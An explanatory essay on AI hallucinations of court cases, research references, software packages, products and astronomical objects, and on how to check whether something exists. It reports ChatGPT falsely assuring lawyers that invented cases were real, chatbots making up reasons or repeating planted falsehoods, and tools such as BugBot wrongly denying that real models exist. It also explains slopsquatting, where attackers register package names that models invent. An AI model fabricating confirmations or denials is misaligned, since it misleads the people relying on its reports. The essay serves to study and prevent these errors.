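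In 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, cited several nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. The court couldn't find the decisions and ordered the lawyers to produce copies. According to an online encyclopedia article, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, the lawyers received a reply from ChatGPT that the cases "indeed exist" and could be found in the legal databases LexisNexis and Westlaw. They then submitted what looked like the text of all but one of the decisions.

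In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He mentions in a footnote to the sanctions order that the counsel defending them accidentally listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in a new brief, then caught the mistake.

The lawyers could have looked up the citations in either database. Instead they relied on confirmation from the model that had invented them, which was no more reliable than its first answer.

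Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of similar court decisions. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* explains that the list mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore omits fake citations that no judge noticed.

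### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references among 111 million references from 2.5 million research papers in four archives. Researchers post preprints on three of them, arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles.

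A program searched two large research indexes for each reference's title and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed non-research references and cleaned up badly extracted titles, and a second search left 1.54% unmatched. The researchers looked for those in Google Scholar.

Some real works are missing from every index, so an unmatched title doesn't prove that a reference was invented. The researchers therefore estimated the overall number of invented references instead of judging each one. The share of references without a match had been fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and they counted only the rise above that earlier level as invented. By August 2025, that rise amounted to 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If those trends continued to December, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

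This estimate would be too high if authors had also begun to cite more real works that the indexes miss. But that wouldn't explain why invented references were more common in papers whose abstracts had more signs of AI writing. The estimate may also be too low, because the program checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors would pass. The researchers also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented title that enough authors had copied would count as real.

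An audit in The Lancet by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer invented references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the audit identified 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. But the audit could check only references with a PubMed number or a DOI, a permanent code for a publication, so it would have missed any invented reference that had neither. It counted a reference as invented only if the number or DOI didn't match the rest of the reference and the title couldn't be found anywhere.

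Zhao and colleagues found few papers with mostly invented references. Most of the growth came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were untraceable. Rates were higher in computer science and the social sciences, in small teams, and among authors with few earlier publications. When an invented reference named real researchers, they tended to be productive and highly cited, so a famous name is little evidence that a reference is real.

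Moderators and reviewers catch few of these invented references. Papers that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted papers, but the researchers estimate that 78.8% of invented references still got through. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after publication. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that roughly one in twenty papers accepted at the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably invented.

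### From 17% to 0.14%

In January 2026, the information systems researcher H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. İlter withdrew the figure in November after a reader's question. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) explains that most of these "phantoms" were errors made by the program that checked the citations.

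The program read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often go missing. It would join a valid DOI to the words after it, look up the result and find nothing. Records of such failures carried the note "confirmed hallucination". The program also mistook pieces of tables for references. Of the 939 citations it classified as phantoms, 208 matched no reference in the papers, 652 were real works that a better program found automatically, and none of the rest turned out to be invented.

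For the new audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and found 13 invented ones among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first program had flagged hundreds of real works and missed all 13 invented ones, nine of which were in papers from which it had extracted no references. The new figure isn't exact either, because an AI assistant drafted the verdicts on the 326 hardest references and only İlter reviewed them. Four references remained unresolved, but counting them all as invented would raise the rate only to 0.19%.

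Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, where they still made up only about 2% of the references. This fits the thin spread Zhao and colleagues found.

### How often checkers flag real references

Chatbots and specialised checkers make this mistake too. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several on 2,889 real references and 467 faulty ones, all from actual papers and other scholarly records. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) took correct entries from publication databases and changed details in some. CiteAudit and CiteTracer are the researchers' own tools.

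| Checker | Tested by | Real references flagged as fake | Faulty references caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Shi and colleagues | 48% | 78% |
| GPTZero | Shi and colleagues | 47% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shi and colleagues | 26% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Shi and colleagues | 14% | 75% |
| CiteAudit | Shi and colleagues | 5% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | Li and colleagues | 6% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Li and colleagues | 2% | 87% |
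| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Li and colleagues | 3% | 46% |
| CiteTracer | Li and colleagues | 3% | 99.8% |

The newer chatbots seem to flag far fewer real references, but they were also given cleaner ones. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 clean entries, it flagged none of 3,586 real ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% of the same entries. The researchers noticed that chatbots don't reliably search even when told to, which may explain some of these differences.

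Fortune (2026) reports that the company behind GPTZero says its tool is more than 99% accurate. Even if that is true, accuracy is a poor measure here, because if 1% of references were invented, a program that labeled every reference real would be 99% accurate.

Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references from three documents. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real references. RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues built for their audit of conference papers, wrongly flagged 36. The audit's figures are probably much less inflated than that error rate suggests, because Russinovich and colleagues counted only missing works and badly wrong author lists, and ran a web search on doubtful cases.

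In Li and colleagues' test, a reference to a real paper counts as "hallucinated" if the year is wrong. A chatbot that notices the wrong year should correct it. Telling the user that the paper doesn't exist would be a false denial.

CiteTracer can also withhold judgment by returning the verdict "potential". It does this for references that may well be right but that it can't confirm, such as one that lists an author as Kate when the database has Katherine, or one with a page range that no database records. GPT-5.5 had the same option but labeled 64% of these references hallucinated. CiteTracer classified all of them correctly, but it had an advantage because the same researchers designed the categories and the test.

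### Why most flags can be wrong

Invented references are rare, so even a good checker can be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose 1% of references are invented, and a checker catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 3% of real ones. These error rates are close to CiteTracer's. Among 10,000 references, the checker flags 98 of the 100 invented ones and 297 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about a quarter of its 395 flags are right.

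The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common invented references are. At İlter's rate of 0.14%, about 4% of the flags would be right. If 10% of the references were invented, as they might be in a list copied straight from a chatbot, 78% would be right.

If a program wrongly flags 3% of real references, and its errors are independent, a paper with 50 real references has a 78% chance of getting at least one flag. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of computational linguistics conferences, argues that several flags in one paper are much stronger evidence, because matching errors rarely come in a row. But the same paper would still have a 44% chance of two or more flags. Its chance of five or more would be under 2%, although the errors often won't be independent, because a program that misreads one entry in a bibliography may misread others in the same style.

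A second check helps a great deal if it works differently from the first, but searching the same index again would help much less. Suppose someone reviews the 395 flags with the same error rates as the program but makes independent mistakes. About 96 invented references and 9 real ones would still be flagged, so more than nine in ten flags would be right.

### What a flag can cost

Wrongly flagging a reference as invented matters more now that invented references carry penalties. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, treats them as a breach of its ethics code and rejects papers that contain them (ICLR, 2025). Its automatic checker had a "significant false positive rate" (ICLR, 2026), flagging, for example, references that gave a foreign title in English translation. At least three people therefore reviewed each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. Li and colleagues collected 807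 invented references from 647 of the rejected submissions, which means many papers must have been rejected over a single reference.

ACL, a computational linguistics conference, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026. An automated system flagged their references, and experts confirmed that the cited works didn't exist.

arXiv can ban an author from posting papers for a year. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as invented references. Some authors must then have their work peer reviewed and accepted before they can post it on arXiv, typically for three papers. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm each case and that authors can appeal. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026)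 reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

These safeguards fit the earlier rule for weighing harms. If a false denial does 100 times as much harm as withholding judgment, a checker should call a reference invented only when the chance that it is real is below 1%. In the illustration, a reference flagged once still has a 75% chance of being real.

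### Requests for documents that never existed

People also ask librarians and archivists for sources that a chatbot made up. The International Committee of the Red Cross runs some of the world's most used research archives, and its *Important notice* warns that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two invented examples, the Journal of International Relief and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

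The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generated about 15% of its emailed reference questions, according to AllMind's summary of the Scientific American report. Some cite books or original documents that do not exist. Libraries plan to limit the time staff spend on such references, and to ask researchers to check them first and say where they came from.

A published article should exist in many copies and appear in several indexes, so failing to find one is suspicious. A letter may exist in a single copy, in a box that nobody has catalogued in detail, so failing to find it after a day in the archive is much weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

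An archive issues its own catalogue numbers, so if its records are complete it can say that it never issued a particular one, much as Reiter's airline knew its own flights. The letter may still exist, because someone may have copied the number wrongly. The Red Cross also mentions incomplete citations and documents held by other institutions, and it asks people not to assume that it is withholding a document it can't find.

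Many models decline questions about unfamiliar things, so the Red Cross goes too far when it says that chatbots always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. But a user who has received a convincing catalogue number may suspect the archive of a mistake before suspecting the chatbot. A chatbot that suggests an archival document should therefore say whether it found the document in a catalogue or produced the reference from memory.

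### Checking a reference in order

If a reference has an identifier such as a DOI, the quickest first check is for the model to look it up and compare the title on record with the cited title. A failed lookup doesn't prove that the reference was invented. İlter found 41 real works with faulty identifiers, 30 of which led to a different work. Two others had codes that a publisher displays as DOIs but never registered. An invented reference can also have a working identifier. One had the correct arXiv number of Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, but a longer title and a made-up list of authors.

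*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate dead links from links that never existed. A saved copy is good evidence that the page once existed, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it never did, because the archive doesn't save every page.

The model should then search for the title in more than one index, and try the original language if the title looks like a translation. Preprint titles often change, so it should also search for distinctive words. One invented reference in İlter's audit credited a real system, REPE, to the wrong people under the wrong title, and a search for the system's name could lead to the paper that introduced it. The model should count a result as a match only if it is the work itself. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google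 Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them, so an invented paper can have its own search result.

If the title search finds nothing, the best place to look is the journal's table of contents, which usually lists everything in the issue. No general index is guaranteed to be complete. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and some detail in it was demonstrably false, such as a starting page on which no paper starts. A reference that merely omitted the authors or the venue didn't count. A similar check works for court decisions, because a citation usually gives the volume and page where the decision should be.

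The next step is to check the authors. If they are real, their publication lists may include a paper that the indexes missed, or the real paper behind a garbled reference. Comparing author names automatically isn't enough. In İlter's audit, this missed seven of the nine references that combined parts of real works, mostly because the altered titles no longer led to the originals. It also flagged dozens of real works. İlter found the other seven by reading the entries, and noticed that the same invented co-authors appeared on more than one of them.

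The model still has to read the work after finding it. Zhao and colleagues think that real papers cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented papers, and harder to detect. A lawyer who cites a real case for something the judge never said may mislead the court as much as one who cites an invented case.

### When "not found" becomes "does not exist"

İlter's new audit separates references that were searched for but not found from references that couldn't be checked, for example because a database didn't respond. A model should make the same distinction in its replies, because a search that never ran gives no evidence about whether a reference exists.

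A model may go from saying "I could not find it" to saying "it does not exist" when every relevant search has run without errors and the work is missing from a complete list that would have to include it. For a journal article, that list is the issue's table of contents. The evidence is stronger if a different article occupies the cited pages, or if the model can trace the parts of the reference to several real works. The model should still deny only the reference as written, since the authors may have published something similar elsewhere.

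| What the checks found | What the model can say |
|---|---|
| A database didn't respond. | I haven't been able to check this reference. |
| Every search worked, but none found the paper. | I couldn't find this paper. It may be missing from the indexes I searched. |
| The paper is real, but the year is wrong. | This paper exists, but it came out in 2021, not 2022. |
| The issue contains no such article, another article is on those pages, and the authors don't list it. | The journal didn't publish this article in that issue. The reference seems to be invented. |
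| The archive has never issued that catalogue number. | The archive has no item with this number. The number may be wrong, or the document may be somewhere else. |

A model without a search tool can rarely get past the first row. It may recognise a famous paper and notice that a citation lists the wrong authors, but it does not remember everything that any journal has published. If it supplied the reference earlier in the conversation, it should say so and tell the user where to look it up. Confirming it from memory would repeat ChatGPT's mistake in Mata.

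## Products, software packages and astronomical objects

A *register* is a list meant to cover everything of one kind, such as a journal's table of contents. Programmers have a register of public software packages that is complete almost by definition, but nobody keeps one for products. Astronomers have complete lists of some of the names they have assigned, but those lists omit most objects in the sky.

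### What a missing entry proves

The rule for empty searches applies here too. If a register lists a share *s* of the real things and none of the invented ones, a missing entry multiplies the odds that a thing is real by 1 − *s*. The table shows the resulting probability that it is real.

| Share of real things the register lists | If the probability was 50% before the lookup | If it was 80% |
|---|---|---|
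| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 10% | 47% | 78% |

With the penalties used earlier for ordinary questions, a model should deny a claim only if the claim is less than 20% likely to be true. If the claim is 50% likely before the register is checked, a missing entry justifies a denial when the register lists more than 75% of real items. If the claim is 80% likely beforehand, the register has to list about 94% of them.

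The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) includes species names invented by mixing parts of real ones. To confirm that the names were invented, it checks them against a database of over 145,000 taxonomic records. Biologists have named well over a million species, so a name's absence from the database is weaker evidence than the database's size suggests.

### Packages that code models make up

Programmers save work by installing *packages* of code that other people have written and shared. Python programmers get most of their packages from the PyPI index, and JavaScript programmers get most of theirs from npm. The command `pip install`, followed by a name, normally fetches whatever package PyPI has under that name and fails if there is none. The index therefore largely determines which public packages exist, much as Reiter's airline determines which flights exist.

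Models that write code often recommend packages that aren't in the package index. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

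Many of these invented names were predictable, as about 45% came back every time the researchers repeated a prompt, according to *Package Hallucinations* (2025), the team's own summary. Some models could also recognise their inventions afterwards. ChatGPT and DeepSeek models were about 80% accurate when the researchers asked them to re-examine the names. Similarly, many models in PhantomBench did better when asked directly whether a thing exists.

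Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same prompts in April 2026. The table shows the percentage of package mentions that were invented.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
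| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

These rates are about the same as those of the best commercial models in 2024, but the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, is no longer far behind. The test may make all five models look better than they are, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and could have been in their training text. But the companies have released stronger models since April, and Churilov didn't test coding agents that can look a package up before recommending it.

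Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. Giving the models retrieved information lowered this rate to 11.5%. Some methods that only change how a model picks its next word raised the rate, in one case to 32.3%.

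### When the index check is wrong

A program that checks whether packages exist can also make false denials. Churilov compared the models' suggestions with 2025 package lists for the first three versions of the paper, then looked up the remaining 2,464 suspect names in the live indexes for the fourth, in November 2026. Of these, 161 belonged to packages that had already existed when a model named them. An old list, like an old training cutoff, makes anything newer look invented.

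Other errors came from packages with two names. For example, Python programmers install an image-processing package as `opencv-python` but load it with `import cv2`. A checker that looks for the import name in an index of install names may conclude that correct code is wrong. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 189 of the 1,394 mentions that Churilov had counted as invented were import names of real packages. Together with the packages missing from the old lists and one spelling variant, these made up about 17% of the 1,394.

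Python also comes with many built-in modules, which PyPI needn't list because programmers never have to install them. In the test of eight models, failing to account for these modules would have put the rate of invented packages at 32.3% instead of 24.7%.

Churilov's new procedure is a good model for any denial based on a register. A name counted as absent only if two different lookup methods failed to find it in each of two rounds, at least 12 hours apart. If a server returned an error or the methods gave different results, the name counted as unknown.

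Even a correct lookup covers only public packages. Companies keep their own packages on private servers, so if an employee asks why an internal package won't install, saying it doesn't exist would probably be a false denial. Suggesting a public package with the same name could be worse. Churilov cites a 2021 demonstration by Alex Birsan that installation software can silently replace a company's internal package with a public one of the same name.

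The name may also belong to a package in another programming language. According to the security company Aikido, 8.7% of the Python package names that models invented were names of real JavaScript packages.

The model can safely say "PyPI has no package with this name today", which is a narrower claim than "no such package exists" but is enough for someone about to run an install command.

### Why a package that exists can be a trap

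Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither reviews a first upload. An attacker can ask a model many coding questions, note which package names it invents, and publish malicious code under one of them. When the model later gives another programmer the same name, the install command works and the attacker's code runs on their computer.

This is called *slopsquatting*. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson suggested the word in an April 2025 conversation about how someone could use a package index's logs of failed requests to find out which nonexistent packages developers were trying to install.

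The security researcher Bar Lanyado had already shown that people would install such packages. Models kept recommending `huggingface-cli`, which is not the real package's name. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months, according to *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, a post on Willison's blog. Some of those downloads were probably automated, since security scanners and mirror sites also download new packages. AI agents may now make the same mistake without a programmer involved. In January 2026, a researcher at Aikido registered the invented npm name `react-codeshift`, which agents were already trying to run.

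Attackers don't seem to register most invented names. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov counted as invented, 25 (about 1%) had a package within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers and index staff also reserve names, so many of the other packages may be harmless. Churilov had accidentally published a list of the names that all five models invented, but those names were no more likely to gain a package than the rest, though the comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect.

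If about 4% of package mentions are invented, and 1% of invented names gain a package within six months, roughly one mention in 2,500 leads to a package that someone registered after the model invented the name. The risk to one programmer is small, but millions of requests would give attackers many opportunities. The figure excludes older malicious packages. The five models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the indexes have since removed.

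A successful lookup can mislead a model as badly as a failed one. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested code models that run locally and found that half of the package names they flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was `pil`. Programmers load a popular image library as PIL but install it as Pillow. A simple existence check would have passed all of these names, so they added a second program that judges a package from its name and its PyPI record.

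Spracklen and colleagues use the phrase "the illusion of verification" for the belief that a list of real packages is enough protection. They point out that attackers can also write convincing instructions and set up a fake project page. Copying the install command from the project's own website is safer than starting from a name and seeing whether it works.

The date of a package's first upload is also useful evidence. If a model suggests a package name from memory and PyPI shows that the first upload came after the model's training cutoff, the model can't have learned about that package in training. The match might be a coincidence, but someone may also have registered the name because models keep inventing it. The model should tell the user this instead of treating the lookup as confirmation.

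### Invented brands and features

Nobody keeps a complete list of products. Some narrower lists are nearly complete, such as a regulator's list of licensed medicines or a manufacturer's list of its current phones. A company register can show that a firm exists, but it doesn't list what the firm sells. An AI model can usually check a small brand's products only by searching the web.

HalluLens tested how models respond to invented businesses, events and product brands, such as a JetPrintIMIO printer. GPT-4o accepted 19% of them as real and Claude 3 Sonnet 13%, while two Mistral models accepted more than three quarters. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet accepted invented species and medicines much more often, at 66% and 60% respectively. All these models are from 2024 or earlier.

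The benchmark's makers searched the web for the names of the businesses and products to confirm that they were invented, which is weaker evidence than checking a register. One of the invented businesses was a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and a small shop could easily have that name and no website. A model that denied the shop existed could therefore be wrong, while one that said it didn't know the shop would be right either way.

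Mateusz Makosiewicz, who works for the marketing software company Ahrefs, ran a more elaborate test, described in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (2025). He built a website for Xarumei, an imaginary maker of luxury paperweights, and then put 56 questions to eight AI products. Most of the questions assumed something false, such as a celebrity endorsement or a defective batch.

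The two ChatGPT models handled 53 or 54 of the questions well. Perplexity failed about 40% of them, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Microsoft's Copilot made up reasons when asked why everyone on X was praising Xarumei's paperweights. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often doubted that the brand existed, and Claude denied its existence every time.

Makosiewicz then planted three contradictory articles and published an official FAQ on the brand's site. Gemini had previously answered that Xarumei might be fictional, but now it gave a founder's name and an employee count from a planted article. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted falsehoods in 37–39% of their answers, compared with under 7% for the ChatGPT models, which usually cited the FAQ. Claude still answered that the brand did not exist.

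Claude made no false endorsements, but the test can't show that it would have treated a real brand any better. A genuine start-up a few weeks old might also have one website, no press coverage and no customers on Reddit. Claude never used the website, possibly because the version Makosiewicz tested had no search tool switched on, so it would presumably have denied that the start-up existed too. Makosiewicz calls this bad news for new brands. It would have been better for Claude to say that it didn't recognise Xarumei and couldn't check whether it existed.

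Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* objects that an invented brand has no official truth for other pages to contradict. Xarumei had no history and no links from other sites, so nothing marked its own site as more authoritative than the planted articles. The objection is fair for the question of who founded the company, but it doesn't excuse Copilot, which made up reasons for the praise before the planted articles existed.

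When a subject has no register, a model can still check the details that come with it, as ChatGPT did in one of its better answers. A question mentioned the paperweight brand Xarumei's workshop in Nova City, California, and GPT-5 replied that there was no such city. Lists of American cities are close to complete, so the model could refute the address even though it had no list of paperweight makers. This doesn't prove that the brand doesn't exist, but it is a good reason to doubt whoever supplied the address.

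A false claim about a product can also become true. Soundslice, a website for learning music, turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back. In 2025, its founder, Adrian Holovaty, noticed people uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained guitar music typed as plain text. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) explains that ChatGPT had been falsely telling people Soundslice could play this format. So many people arrived expecting the feature that the company built it.

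Before Soundslice could read the format, ChatGPT's advice was a false endorsement. Afterwards, a model that relied on older text to say Soundslice couldn't read it would be making a false denial. Software companies often add features, so a report that one is missing may be out of date.

### Denying a phone that is on sale

In June 2025, a T3 editor asked ChatGPT for the best phone to buy. ChatGPT recommended the iPhone 15 Pro and said the iPhone 16 was expected in autumn 2024. T3's *ChatGPT doesn't believe the iPhone 16 Pro exists* (2025) reports that the editor told it the iPhone 16 Pro had come out nine months earlier and pointed it to his review. ChatGPT replied that "there might be some confusion here" and that the phone had not officially been released. When he worded the question differently, ChatGPT showed him the iPhone 16 range, with pictures.

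The model could have done better without a search. It predicted an autumn 2024 release, so it should have used the current date to conclude that the phone was probably already on sale. A review by someone who had used the phone should have removed most of the remaining doubt.

Software can make the same mistake with another model's name. BugBot, a tool in the AI code editor Cursor, checks proposed changes for errors. *FALSE BUG*, a user's report on Cursor's forum, describes a change that switched a program to the model `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`. BugBot flagged the name as invalid on the grounds that "Claude 4" didn't exist and that the name broke Anthropic's naming conventions. The user guessed that BugBot ran on an older model that hadn't received the current date.

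Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and changed the word order in its model names. A naming pattern learned from past products is weak evidence against a new one, because the company can change it at any time. But Anthropic publishes a nearly complete list of the model names its service accepts. BugBot could have checked that list, or at least said that it didn't recognise the name. If the user had trusted BugBot, he would have put the older model back.

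The opposite mistake is to assume that the next number in a series is a product already on sale. When the iPhone 14 was Apple's newest phone, Tom's Hardware's *Google and Bing AI Bots Hallucinate AMD 9950X3D, Nvidia RTX 5090 Ti* asked chatbots about future products. The chatbots described processors and graphics cards that didn't exist, although Google's Bard usually said that made-up iPhones and Galaxy phones weren't out yet. AMD released a Ryzen 9 9950X3D in 2025, so a model that still denied the chip existed would then have been wrong.

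When a name continues a series, a model's initial estimate of how likely the named thing is to exist should depend on the current date. If a company has released a new phone every autumn for a decade, the next one very likely exists a year after the model's cutoff, but any specific size or price for it is still a guess.

### Names in the sky

Astronomers name most objects by rule, so a model can sometimes refute a designation without looking it up. The Minor Planet Center, which works under the International Astronomical Union, assigns designations to new asteroids and comets. A new asteroid's designation starts with the year of discovery. The first letter after the year gives the half-month, from A for 1–15 January to Y for 16–31 December, leaving out I. The second letter gives the order of discovery within the half-month, again without I. After 25 objects the second letter starts again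 with a number added, so A to Z is followed by A1 to Z1.

There seems to be no published test of chatbots on invented asteroids, stars or planets. Jung and Gonen invented festivals, elections and natural disasters, among other things, but no celestial objects. The closest test is a question in *HALoGEN* (2025), another benchmark, which asked for three planets in the solar system whose names end in "a". There are none, and models could answer "no response", but Llama 3 70B listed "Alba; Neptuna; Pluta". The model had surely learned the names of all eight planets, so knowing a complete list doesn't help if the model doesn't use it.

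Suppose a user asks how wide the asteroid 2019 ZK4 is. Under the naming rules, the letter after the year shows the half-month of discovery and never goes past Y, so the model can say outright that no asteroid can have that designation.

Suppose the user swaps the letters and asks about 2019 KZ4. K stands for the second half of May, and Z4 for the 125th object of that half-month, because Z is the 25th letter used and the 4 means that four rounds of 25 came before. The Minor Planet Center assigns these designations in order, so 2019 KZ4 exists if astronomers reported at least 125 objects from those two weeks. They usually report far more, so it almost certainly exists, even though few models will recognise it.

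A good answer to the first question would say that the designation is impossible and ask whether the user meant 2019 KZ4. It shouldn't give that asteroid's width without mentioning the change of designation, and probably shouldn't give a width at all without a lookup.

If a designation follows the rules, the model has to choose the right catalogue to check. The Minor Planet Center assigns asteroid designations, so its records should include all of them. SIMBAD is a database of objects outside the solar system, so failing to find an asteroid there is no evidence that it doesn't exist. SIMBAD also concentrates on objects that appear in scientific papers. The Gaia space telescope has catalogued well over a billion stars, most of which SIMBAD doesn't include, so a star can have a valid Gaia number and no SIMBAD entry.

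The NASA Exoplanet Archive lists more than 6,000 confirmed planets around other stars. It includes only planets that meet its criteria, and its staff need time to add new discoveries, so a planet announced this week may be missing. Astronomers call the first planet they find around a star "b", the next "c" and so on. If a user asks about planet "a" of some star, the model can correct the name without consulting the archive.

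### Bodies that nobody has seen

A catalogue of known objects can't show whether an undetected one exists. By 2025, astronomers had found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide but fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres. They had found only a small fraction of those around 20 metres wide. An asteroid of that size exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, and astronomers had not detected it beforehand.

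If someone claims that an asteroid several kilometres wide crosses the Earth's orbit, its absence from the catalogue is good evidence against the claim. For a 20-metre asteroid, absence is almost no evidence. There are almost certainly undiscovered asteroids of that size, but a user who gives the exact orbit of one needs to explain how they know it.

In his 1952 essay "Is There a God?", the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined claiming that a china teapot, too small to see with any telescope, orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but Russell thought it would be nonsense to say that people therefore had no right to doubt it. He used the example to argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever makes such a claim.

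A denial still needs evidence. In a 2014 interview with the New York Times, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that there is plenty of evidence against the teapot, because it could have got there only if some country had launched it, and everyone would have heard about that. This is Goldberg's inference from missing news, and it works well here. The teapot is so unlikely that a model can say there isn't one.

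A widely publicized launch like that has since happened. In February 2018, SpaceX sent a Tesla sports car into an orbit around the sun that reaches beyond Mars. In January 2025, the Minor Planet Center mistakenly announced the car as an asteroid, 2018 CN41, and withdrew the announcement within a day. Even when a register issues its own names, an entry shows only that someone observed something, not that they identified it correctly.

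The history of Neptune and Vulcan shows that a true claim and a false one can look very similar before anyone has checked them. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position on the first night he looked.

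Le Verrier then turned to Mercury, whose orbit was rotating slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. In 1859 he proposed that one or more unseen bodies closer to the sun were responsible. A French country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported that he had watched a small dark spot cross the sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him and accepted the spot as a planet, which became known as Vulcan.

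In 1860 there were good reasons to take the proposed planet Vulcan seriously. Le Verrier had predicted it using the same method that had led him to Neptune, and an observer had reported seeing it. But astronomers kept looking for it during eclipses and never reliably found it. Suppose Vulcan started with an 80% chance of being real, and each search had a 50% chance of finding it if it were there. After five independent failures, the chance that it was real would be about 11%. These numbers are illustrative, but repeated searches can justify a denial in this way even when no single search does.

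The failed searches left Mercury's odd orbit unexplained until 1915, when Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity predicts the extra rotation without any new planet. That removed the main reason for believing in Vulcan. A chatbot can now say firmly that Vulcan doesn't exist. In 1860, the right reply would have been that Le Verrier had inferred the planet from Mercury's orbit and that other astronomers had yet to confirm it.

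### A planet withdrawn and a comet too new to know

The name Vulcan came back in 2018, when astronomers announced a planet around HD 26965, a star that Star Trek fans regard as Mr Spock's home sun. They had measured a wobble in the star's light that repeated about every 42 days, which a planet pulling on the star could cause. But the star rotates in roughly the same time, so dark patches on its surface could produce a similar signal, as the astronomers had acknowledged. In 2024, a team led by Abigail Burrows used more precise measurements to show that the signal came from the star itself.

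A model trained mostly on text from before 2024 may recognise the name HD 26965 b and therefore confidently describe it as a planet, with a mass and an orbit from real scientific papers. Saying that nobody ever reported such a planet would also be false. A correct answer explains that astronomers announced the planet in 2018 and that later measurements showed it probably isn't there. A model that can search should therefore check whether a planet is still on the confirmed list, especially if the evidence for it was a single faint signal.

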